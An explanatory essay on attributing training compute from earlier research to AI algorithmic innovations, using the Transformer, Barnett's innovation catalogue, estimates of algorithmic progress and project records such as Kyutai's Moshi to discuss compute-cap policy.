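# How to attribute compute from predecessor research to an algorithmic innovation

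## The problem of counting earlier research

AI researchers test new methods mostly by training models with them, which uses computation. How much computation an advance took matters to forecasters, who use it to judge how fast methods will keep improving. It also matters for policy, because some proposals would restrict researchers' access to chips partly to slow that improvement. The amount is hard to determine because every method builds on earlier ones, whose development also used computation. A total may include all, some, or none of that earlier work.

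The Transformer, the neural network design behind current large language models, illustrates the problem. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it for machine translation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the experiments in that paper used about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. This figure excludes the computation behind the methods that the paper took from earlier research. One of these is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some input words than to others as it produces each output word. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already used it for translation in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), training four models for about five days each and one version for much longer. Other earlier methods include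 byte-pair encoding (which splits words into reusable fragments), the Adam optimiser (a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training) and residual connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer).

Adding just two pieces of earlier research changes the figure considerably. Barnett's estimate for byte-pair encoding is 9.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would raise the Transformer's total by a little over a fifth, to 4.9 × 10¹⁹. Vaswani and colleagues also took a method of splitting words from Google's previous translation system, GNMT, and they estimate that training a single English–French version of GNMT took 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Including that brings the total to about 1.9 × 10²⁰, nearly five times the figure for the Transformer paper alone. (Both totals are sums of published numbers, not published estimates.) One could fairly object that a way of splitting words is a small thing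 to borrow, and that GNMT's training compute went into a recurrent architecture that the Transformer discarded. That may well be right, but the total then depends heavily on a judgement about what to count.

### Operations, chips and training runs

"Compute" can mean either the total number of operations (in FLOP) or hardware capacity, which is the number of operations per second that the available chips can perform (in TFLOP/s, or trillions per second). Vaswani and colleagues estimated the total for their models by multiplying the training time, the number of chips and an estimate of each chip's sustained rate. Their smaller model trained for 12 hours on eight chips that they rated at 9.5 TFLOP/s each, for a total of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Four of these chips running for 24 hours would give the same total with half the capacity.

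An innovation can take very little total compute to develop but still need a lot of hardware capacity. By Barnett's count, ZeRO, a technique for splitting the memory used in training across many chips, took negligible FLOP to develop but needed 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, roughly 590 times the capacity he lists for the Transformer. Developers need many chips to test such a technique, but only for a few training steps rather than a full training run.

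An algorithmic innovation is a change of method that lets a model be trained better or with fewer resources. The change may be in the architecture, the optimiser, the handling of data or, as with ZeRO, how the work is divided across machines. Together such changes make up algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Barnett cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that this amount falls by a factor of about three each year.

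The compute behind an innovation also differs from the compute behind a model. Published training costs usually refer to the final training run, which produces the released model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives 2.788 million Nvidia H800 GPU hours for the full training of DeepSeek-V3, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The company says this excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (tests that remove or alter one component to see what it contributes). DeepSeek-V3 also took two main parts of its architecture from DeepSeek-V2, where the company had already tested them.

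Counting only the final training run usually leaves out most of the compute used in research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of the actual operations is probably somewhat higher, because research tends to keep chips less busy than a final run does. For one spoken-dialogue model, Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts the final training at under 4% of the project's compute. Most of the search for better methods happens outside the final run, so the compute used in that run is a poor guide to how much was needed to find the model's methods.

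### Barnett's catalogue

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes his study as the first empirical investigation of how much compute it takes to develop the innovations in leading open models. He presented it at a workshop in July 2025 and called it "some initial work".

He began with two models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each was the best open model when it was released, and its developers had published a lot about how they trained it. Because Llama 3 grew out of Llama 2 and LLaMA 1, and DeepSeek-V3 out of DeepSeek-V2, he went through the documentation of all five. He counted an innovation if the developers had used it in pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, regardless of how often other researchers cited it. He also included work that had only "inspired" a modification, provided the developers cited it. This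 gave him 36 innovations.

For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used to train every model in the original paper and added up the results. For the Transformer, the total included both the main models and the ablations. He also recorded the hardware's capacity where the paper gave enough detail. Some values came from correspondence with the papers' authors.

He sorted the innovations into six categories: architecture (8 entries), data and tokenisation (4), efficiencies (7), scaling laws (2), scaling training (9) and training (6). The table has one entry from each.

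| Innovation | What it does | Category | Date | FLOP | TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits words into reusable fragments | Data and tokenisation | Aug 2015 | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 22.6 |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | Architecture | June 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 84.8 |
| ZeRO | Spreads training memory across chips | Scaling training | Oct 2019 | Negligible | 50,000 |
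| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against amount of data | Scaling laws | Mar 2022 | 1.05 × 10²³ | Not given |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | Efficiencies | May 2022 | 6.22 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | Training | Apr 2024 | 3.85 × 10²³ | Not given |

Multi-token prediction, the largest entry in the catalogue, took almost 10,000 times as much compute as the Transformer. Nine innovations, a quarter of the catalogue, took negligible FLOP. Eight of them are faster or leaner ways of doing a calculation without changing its mathematical result, so nobody had to train a large model to see whether quality suffered. The ninth is SentencePiece, a tool for splitting text into tokens. But mathematical equivalence does not guarantee a low FLOP count. FlashAttention also leaves the result of attention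 unchanged, and Barnett counted 6.22 × 10²⁰ FLOP in its paper's experiments.

Barnett derived a growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year from the entries with non-negligible FLOP, and concluded from the whole catalogue that limits on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Both results are based on an innovation's "own compute", the compute used in the work that introduced it, excluding any used for its predecessors.

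### What the catalogue leaves out

Barnett acknowledges, under the heading of research lineage, that his estimates do not account for "the cumulative compute of the prior work upon which that innovation builds". An innovation's research lineage is all the earlier work it depends on, directly or indirectly. An ancestor is any piece of that work that a count includes.

Adding up all 36 entries in the catalogue would not correct the omission, because many predecessors are missing. Byte-pair encoding, a predecessor of the Transformer, has an entry, but the 2014 attention paper and residual connections do not. The catalogue lists AdamW at 1.76 × 10¹⁹ FLOP but omits Adam, the optimiser it modifies. Barnett looked for innovations that the developers of five recent models had adopted, and an older idea tends not to get its own entry when a newer one incorporates it.

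Like Barnett, *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), an earlier comparison of companies' research, tied each innovation to a single paper. It traced each innovation in language models to the earliest publication that introduced it. This convention is sensible for deciding which company gets the credit, but it works less well for counting compute because it leaves out the earlier research that the paper drew on.

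Two more of Barnett's stated limitations also bias his estimates downward. First, he could count only the experiments that researchers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and early exploration. For the Transformer, the unreported work may be large. The paper's main table of experiments compares the base model with 18 variants and one larger model, but its contribution note credits one author with testing "countless model variants". Second, he counted only the initial research, although showing that a method still works at large scale can take more compute than inventing it. He puts the first paper on fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to fill a gap in a text, at 6.55 × 10²² FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation of the method, which his catalogue lists separately, at 8.64 × 10²² FLOP.

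For these reasons Barnett calls his figures a lower bound on the compute used, but not on the compute required. He counted only part of the compute used, so the total must be at least as large, apart from estimation errors. The compute required is the least that would have been enough, which could be far less than a well-supplied laboratory used. Researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on the unpromising ones.

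The Transformer could have been demonstrated with much less compute than the paper used. The paper's smaller model took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, about a twelfth of Barnett's total for the paper, and it beat every earlier published system at English–German translation. It scored 27.3 on BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality, against 26.36 for the best earlier system. It is less clear whether a team with so much less compute could have found the design, given all the untabulated variants.

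Counting earlier research widens the gap between the compute used for an innovation and the compute required for it. The earlier research's compute adds to the total used, but its effect on the compute required depends on how much work that research saved. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) expresses this saving as W⁻ − W⁺, where W⁺ is the least work an innovation takes when the products of earlier research are available and W⁻ is the least work it takes without them. This definition doesn't tie the saving to the amount of compute the earlier research used. For example, a paper on attention that used little compute may have spared later researchers an enormous search, while a large training run may have spared them very little. The sum of the earlier research's compute therefore measures how much people used on the way to an innovation. Someone starting today who can read the published papers would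 probably need much less.

A limited search in October 2026 found no published recount that adds ancestors' compute to Barnett's figures. In the nearest later work, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) splits algorithmic progress into individual innovations according to their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an innovation's benefit without using it. Based on its partly extrapolated evidence, two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older recurrent design to the Transformer, and the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size against data. Because this work estimates the innovations' benefit, it could usefully complement an estimate of the compute used to develop them but not replace it.

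Anyone who wants a lineage total, meaning an innovation's own compute plus some share of its ancestors' compute, therefore has to construct it, and the order of the steps matters. The first step is to decide what question the total should answer, because a regulator who asks what one laboratory could discover under a compute limit needs a different total from a historian who asks how much compute an idea took worldwide. The second is to estimate the innovation's own compute, including as much of the unreported work as the evidence allows, and the third is to choose the ancestors. Many innovations share the same ancestors, so the fourth step is to set a rule for dividing the ancestors' compute among them. Without such a rule, the same few days of training in 2014 could be counted in full toward every later innovation that uses attention. The last step, which depends on all the others, is to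 recompute the totals for the catalogue and see whether Barnett's conclusions about compute limits and growth hold up.

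## Choosing the question and the starting point

A historian, an engineer who plans to repeat the work, a regulator and a research funder would each treat the earlier research differently.

The historian asks how much compute people used on the way to the innovation. The total includes compute from every predecessor, whether or not the innovation strictly needed it, and from the failed experiments around it. GNMT's training compute therefore counts toward the Transformer's total, even though the Transformer discarded GNMT's architecture. There is no natural starting date, so the historian has to pick one and state it.

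The engineer asks how much compute it would take to develop the innovation again, and the answer depends on what the second team knows at the start. A team with every paper published before June 2017 can use attention, byte-pair encoding and residual connections without developing them, while a team with only the papers from before September 2014 would have to develop all three. The description of the starting point should also cover inherited artefacts, because having a copy of a large model is very different from being able to read about it. Inherited artefacts are trained models, datasets or AI-generated outputs that new work uses directly, as opposed to ideas it borrows.

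The regulator wants to know whether researchers could have found the innovation under a compute cap, a legal limit on the operations an actor may perform in a period or on the hardware it may hold. Barnett gives the example of a budget of 10²¹ FLOP that resets every month. Under such a rule, different laboratories could develop the ancestors in different years, each with a fresh budget, so the largest single step often matters more than the sum of the ancestors' compute. A cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per project would allow the Transformer paper and byte-pair encoding, but not one GNMT training run (1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP). Whether this cap blocks the Transformer then depends on whether the Transformer needed GNMT, or whether something that used less compute would have worked as well. If the cap takes effect after the ancestors were published, their compute doesn't matter.

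The funder wants to know how much improvement the research compute produced. Barnett suggests that future work connect the compute used to develop each innovation to its compute-equivalent gain, which would give a "return on compute investment". This is probably the easiest of the four questions to get wrong, because the gain depends on a baseline that often goes unstated.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

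The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and measure how much compute successive designs need to reach it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. For each later design, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images in the training set and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. AlexNet took 90 passes, while EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four, with about half as many operations in each. The compute needed fell 44-fold over that period, halving every 16 months.

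That number depends on the accuracy threshold chosen. AlexNet was already within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30 instead of 44. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that choosing an easy or a hard threshold could change the estimated pace of progress by a factor of around ten. Old designs can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so the new methods look unimportant. They might need an enormous amount to reach a hard threshold, or might never reach it, so the new methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

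A statistical model can use many levels of performance at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models, starting from a known relationship between a model's size, its data and its prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The paper then lets N and D count for more with each passing year, as if a newer model had more parameters and more training text than it did. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth of effective compute follows from the growth of these "effective" quantities. In the paper's preferred version, effective compute doubled every 8.4 months, which is the basis for the common figure of about threefold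 a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, although the paper notes that its data contain no direct observation of even a 10,000-fold gain.

More recent estimates are higher, and vaguer. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

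Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The central values, 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k, give a factor of about 6. But k could be estimated from only three families of Llama models, and the results from those families range from no improvement to a factor of 50.

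*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each capability level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and a subjectively weighted average gives about 60-fold. Both figures are plausibly too high as estimates of improvement in training methods alone. Developers may have tuned later models more closely to the benchmarks, and reasoning models can score better by using more compute when they answer, which a count of training compute leaves out.

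The table converts the published halving times to yearly factors where necessary.

| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | Not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Accuracy on the same image set, at many levels | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
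| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Score on another combined index | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |

All five compare the training compute of individual models, and none counts the compute used to discover the methods. Hernandez and Brown list this among their major limitations. They also note that architecture search, in which a computer tries out many designs automatically, widens the gap between the compute for the final run and that for the whole project. EfficientNet, the last model in their 44-fold comparison, came out of such a search. Their figure includes the compute for the four passes through the data but leaves out the search.

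Ho and colleagues (2025) also exclude distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of another model. This makes sense because they want to relate capability to the compute in the final run, and a distilled model also benefits from the compute that went into its teacher. However, their estimate therefore leaves out some of the clearest cases of earlier compute passing into a new model.

So a rate of progress describes the benefit to a developer who already knows the methods. If the rate is sixfold a year, a developer next year needs a sixth of the compute for the same result. That could be true whether the research behind the improvement used 10¹⁹ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

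### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a more basic problem with these rates. The researchers wanted to know which innovations accounted for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations on a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changing one component at a time and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error.

Most of the effects were small. A newer activation function (the rule that determines each unit's output) reduced compute by a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of representing word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. The choice between common learning rate schedules made less than 5% difference. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, had the largest effect, a factor of 1.87.

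The savings also overlapped. Based on the separate results, the researchers expected to lose a factor of 3.55 when they reverted four components together, but the actual loss was only 1.33. So when returns are calculated one innovation at a time, the individual gains can multiply to more than the whole set delivers.

They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before 2017, at a range of sizes. After subtracting the irreducible part, the Transformer's error fell with compute C as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. A small difference in exponents has a large effect over many orders of magnitude. If f(C) is the factor by which a Transformer can cut its compute and still match an LSTM trained with C, the two fits imply that

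f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

We can calculate from the published fits that each hundredfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 3.6. This agrees with the researchers' measurements of the advantage, 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower one. They put it at about 77 at 2017 compute levels. By contrast, the later refinements to the Transformer gave a roughly constant saving, because an early-style Transformer without them improved with scale at nearly the same rate as a modern one.

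The second innovation with a scale-dependent gain is the Chinchilla rebalancing. Scaling advice from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 had led developers to spend too much of their compute on larger models and too little on more text, and the resulting loss of efficiency grows with the compute budget. The researchers calculated this gain from published scaling formulas instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice, which is uncertain for many models.

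When the results are extrapolated to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the move from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352 and the rebalancing a factor of 3.7. Everything else contributes about 2.6, including a factor of 2 taken from the literature for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. This total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 to be explained. Better data, better tokenisers or many small unlisted improvements might account for the difference.

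The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers roughly five orders of magnitude in compute. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction can lower the total from 3,360 to 485 or raise it to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOP. More careful tuning of large LSTMs, which few people have tried, might also narrow the gap. These changes affect the total much more than they affect the claim that two innovations account for most of the gain.

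When an algorithm's gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. In a hypothetical case, developers train a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same methods and a larger budget. The gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each new scale. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, so its growth rate is zero. The LSTM baseline therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody has invented anything since the first year.

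### Matching the gain to the cost

If the gain depends on the baseline, the research compute has to be counted from that same baseline. The gain came from the methods that the new system uses and the baseline lacks, so the count should include all the compute that went into developing those methods. A narrower count makes the research look too productive, and a wider one includes compute used to develop methods that both systems share.

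The translation results of Hernandez and Brown show how much this can matter. They compared the Transformer with Seq2Seq, an LSTM-based translation system from 2014 whose training took 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The smaller Transformer matched it about 20% of the way through its own training run of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the gain was

4.0 × 10¹⁹ / (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

They also compared the larger Transformer with GNMT, and there the gain was only 9.

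The gain of 61 is measured against Seq2Seq, an LSTM from 2014, so the compute counted for it should include the research done since then. The Transformer's own compute, which is also 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, is not enough, because the Transformer benefited from attention, byte-pair encoding, residual connections and whatever its developers learned from GNMT, none of which Seq2Seq had. Adding byte-pair encoding and one GNMT training run brings the total to 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and attention and residual connections would add more.

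For the gain of 9, the compute to count is roughly the Transformer's own, plus that of any other new method published between GNMT and the Transformer. GNMT already used attention, residual connections and a method of splitting words, so the count excludes the compute spent developing these, as well as GNMT's own training.

To compare these pairs it helps to count gains in halvings of the compute needed, because successive gains multiply while costs add. (The last column is an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate.)

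| Baseline for the gain | Gain | Halvings | Cost charged (FLOP) | Halvings per 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, with own compute only (mismatched) | 61 | 5.9 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 15 |
| Seq2Seq, with the later research added | 61 | 5.9 | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 |
| GNMT, with own compute only | 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 7.9 |

The mismatched pair makes the research look almost five times as productive as the matched pair with the same baseline. Someone who rejects GNMT as an ancestor would get a smaller correction from these figures, since the total compute would then be 4.9 × 10¹⁹ before adding the compute for attention and residual connections. But that disagreement is about which ancestors to include, and it doesn't justify leaving them all out.

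The two matched pairs also differ from each other, but both can be right because one covers three years of research by many groups and the other covers the last step.

A baseline can include components newer than its date. The LSTM in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has an architecture that was available in 2012, but the researchers trained it with AdamW and GPT-2's tokeniser, which uses a form of byte-pair encoding. They trained their Transformer with the same optimiser and tokeniser, so neither contributed to the gain of 77. The predecessor compute should therefore exclude research on the optimiser and tokeniser, even though both came after 2012, but include research on attention and residual connections.

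Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain was 7.2, with a range from 3.3 to 45.7. The figure of 77 is above this range, but it uses a different baseline. Their statistical model accounts separately for each year's general improvement across all architectures, so it compares the Transformer with other architectures of the same date. Those architectures also benefit from much of the earlier research, so the better match for this estimate is a figure close to the Transformer's own compute.

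The gain also has to be given for a specific scale. The compute spent on discovering the Transformer is fixed, but its advantage over an LSTM is a factor of about 8 for a very small model and perhaps several hundred at a 2023 compute budget. A return calculated for a university group may therefore be far too low for a leading company, even though both use the same discovery.

### Whether compute produces the progress

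Even with matching, one objection to all of these measurements is that they are not a causal model of research. They show how much compute new methods save over old ones, but not what would happen if compute stopped growing. Researchers find better methods by running large numbers of experiments, many of which fail or go unreported. On this view, algorithmic progress comes largely from compute. An idea may be available for years before anyone has the hardware to show that it works, so if compute stagnated, the supply of newly proven ideas would run out too. We could not then assume that a threefold yearly improvement, measured while research budgets were growing quickly, would continue under a cap on compute.

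The researchers who made the measurements can accept much of this objection. Hernandez and Brown did not claim to count development costs, and Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that larger budgets and better algorithms had tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Ho and colleagues also assumed in their model, rather than discovered, that efficiency improves with the calendar year regardless of how much compute researchers have. The researchers can reply that a descriptive trend is still useful for forecasting as long as the conditions behind it persist, and the objection doesn't really deny this.

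A stronger reply is that the experiments behind new methods are often much smaller than the largest training runs, so a limit on only the largest runs would not affect most of this research, and algorithmic progress could continue for some time. This seems right for a limit of that kind. But the experiments are small relative to a frontier that has been growing quickly, and the reply is much weaker if the limit also covers experiments.

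The evidence on scale gives the objection some support, though for a different reason. If the largest gains appear only at large scale, a cap on compute could reduce the benefit of existing methods. It could also make new ones harder to spot, because a method with a better scaling exponent may look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, in a small experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore suggests that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress, in contrast to Barnett's conclusion from his catalogue.

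Adding the predecessors' compute would address part of the objection, since earlier discoveries would no longer be treated as if they took no compute. A causal model would still be missing, because a lineage total cannot be used to determine whether half as much compute would have delayed the Transformer by a month, by several years, or not at all.

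## Counting the innovation's own compute

Every lineage total starts from the innovation's own compute, and there are two common ways to estimate it. The first counts the arithmetic inside the model. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that passes through it, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters, and that takes about twice as much arithmetic again. So

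C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed in training, counting repeats. The second method starts from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's maximum arithmetic rate that the training run achieves.

Enough information is public about DeepSeek-V3 to make it a useful test of both methods. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so N has to be the 37 billion parameters active for each token. Using all 671 billion would make the answer 18 times too large. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter by a researcher on the OLMo language models, gives figures of 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million GPU hours for pretraining. The first formula then yields 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of the H800 chip at 989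 TFLOP/s. At that speed, the same chips would have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours, which implies a utilisation of 35%.

Someone who knew only the GPU hours would have to guess the utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining, which would put DeepSeek-V3 between 1.4 and 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Utilisation also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. DeepSeek did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip performs faster. Measured against the 8-bit peak that Denain and Wu use (1,513 TFLOP/s), the same run's utilisation is only 23%. The first formula is usually the safer choice when a paper gives both N and D.

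### The Transformer paper, worked through

Vaswani and colleagues used the hardware method and in effect assumed 100% utilisation, because the speed they used for their P100 chips is close to the rated maximum. For the big model, which trained for 3.5 days, this gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about seven times the figure for the base model.

"Attention Is All You Need" also gives the inputs for the first formula. The base model has 65 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps, and the big model has 213 million and trained for 300,000. Each step used about 25,000 tokens of source text and 25,000 tokens of translation. It is better to count only 25,000 tokens per step in D, because the source tokens pass mainly through the encoder, which reads the original sentence, and the translated tokens through the decoder, which writes the new one. A typical parameter therefore handles only about half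 the tokens. This gives 9.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the base model and 9.6 × 10¹⁸ for the big model. These are 30% and 42% of the paper's own figures, which are believable utilisation rates, so the two methods roughly agree after correcting for utilisation.

The next step is to add up the runs. The tables show 22 translation models: the base and big designs, each trained for two language pairs, and 18 variants of the base design. The variants have 1.2 billion parameters between them and trained for 100,000 steps each. (Every total in the table below is a new calculation from the paper's numbers. The last row assumes that each variant took as long to train as the base model.)

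| Runs counted | Method | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Two big models and one base model | 6ND, 50,000 tokens a step | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| All 22 models | 6ND, 25,000 tokens a step | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| All 22 models | 6ND, 50,000 tokens a step | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| All 22 models | Chips × time, at 9.5 TFLOP/s | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |

Two quite different counts match Barnett's figure of 4.0 × 10¹⁹. The second row fits his description better, because he included ablations and the first row has none. The match could still be a coincidence. None of the rows include the compute Vaswani and colleagues used to train models to parse English sentences, because their paper doesn't give the training time.

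The spread in these estimates affects the total once we add compute from other work. The published figure for GNMT, 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is based on chip count and training time and assumes near-peak speed, like the last row of the table. Adding it to Barnett's figure gives a total 4.5 times the Transformer's own compute, while adding it to the figure calculated the same way, 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, gives a total only about 2.2 times as large as the Transformer's own. Neither ratio is exactly right, but the first overstates GNMT's weight because it mixes two methods.

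### What a published paper omits

All of these counts include only the runs the paper mentions. Measuring how much compute they leave out requires a project whose developers kept full records and let someone else read them. Kyutai, a French laboratory, did this for its spoken-dialogue model, Moshi. The final training run took under 4% of the project's compute.

*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* draws on logs of 3,534 training runs and totals for Helium, the language model from which Kyutai built Moshi. The whole project took nine months and 3.26 million GPU hours. Design and tuning took 71% of the compute, ablations and safety analyses 11%, failed runs 10%, and debugging 3.9%.

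A careful reader of Kyutai's own paper on Moshi could hope to count the final models, the ablations and the safety analyses. That would recover about 15% of the total, so the real figure would be six or seven times the count. (This is arithmetic on the published shares, and it is generous, since it assumes that the paper describes every ablation well enough for an outsider to estimate its compute.)

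The missing part includes runs that worked well enough to compare with others, and at Kyutai these used much more compute than failures and debugging, which accounted for under 14% of the total. The logs contain 1,472 failed runs, 42% of all runs, but Kyutai cancelled most of them quickly and only four used more than a year of GPU time. The largest 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and the 19 largest used 30%. (These figures leave out Helium.) A researcher who asks a laboratory for its records could therefore skip most of them, since the largest 460 or so would have been enough here.

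How much compute a paper omits also depends on how new the work is. Developing Helium, a fairly standard language model, took about 6.5 times the compute of its final run. For Moshi's main model, the ratio was around 40. The data generator, a variant of the main model that Kyutai used to produce training speech, falls in between because Kyutai had already done the hard part when it built the generator. Its final runs took 8% to 11% of the compute for their phases, compared with 1% to 4% for the main model. This is a problem for a catalogue of innovations, because a paper that introduces a new method is likely to have a ratio closer to the main model's than to Helium's.

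Kyutai reported 95% GPU utilisation for Moshi. This figure measures how busy the chips were, which is needed to estimate electricity use, but it is a poor guide to how close they came to peak arithmetic speed. If the chips ran at 15% to 35% of the same 989 TFLOP/s peak, the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the project used between 1.7 and 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using 95% instead would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is almost certainly far too high. About 10% of the compute within Moshi's runs went on testing the model as it trained, which the 6ND formula leaves out.

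Moshi is a single, unusual project, and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* warns against generalising from it. The study gives several reasons for the low final share, including that there was little earlier research on speech-to-speech models to build on, so Kyutai had to do more of its experimenting at large scale. The study also collects figures from other projects. Training the final version of BLOOM, an open language model, took 31% of that project's recorded compute. For OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Morrison and colleagues reported in 2025 that the released models accounted for two thirds of the project's environmental impact. Their 2026 report on the next generation gives 18% of compute for the final runs, with some training phases as low as 2%. Part of this large drop may come from the change in measure from environmental impact to compute.

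Another source of records is the checklist that NeurIPS, the conference where the Transformer paper appeared, has required with each submission since 2021. Researchers seem to have used it very little for this purpose. Its eighth item covers the compute used for each experiment and in total, and under the guidelines a paper should disclose whether the full project needed more than the reported experiments. *IADR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on simulating moving boundaries between materials, gives an unusually full answer. Its listed runs add up to 284 GPU hours, and the whole project used more than 2,900. The project therefore used more than ten times the compute of the listed runs, which is the ratio we want, although this is a small physics model and very different from a language model.

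A plain "yes, we used more" would satisfy the checklist's guideline on undisclosed compute, and nobody audits the figures. The checklist was also introduced four years after the Transformer paper, so it doesn't cover it. For the newer entries in Barnett's catalogue that went through NeurIPS, though, the answers would be worth reading before writing to the researchers.

### Company accounts

Denain and Wu's company-level figures put final runs at between a tenth and a quarter of research and development compute spending. These figures provide an independent check on the project records up to a point, but they rest on more assumptions.

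MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public in January 2026. For the final runs, Denain and Wu took estimates of each model's training FLOP and applied the hardware formula in reverse:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

They ran the calculation 50,000 times, varying the price from $1.50 to $3 an hour and the utilisation over the range given above, with lower values for reinforcement learning. They also set the window for model releases one quarter later than the window for spending, since a company pays for the research some months before a model comes out.

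Hailuo 02, a video generator, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, with a median of $18 million and a range from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. This overcorrects, because the company's total still includes the research on Hailuo, but it shows that we can conclude little from the gap between MiniMax and the other two.

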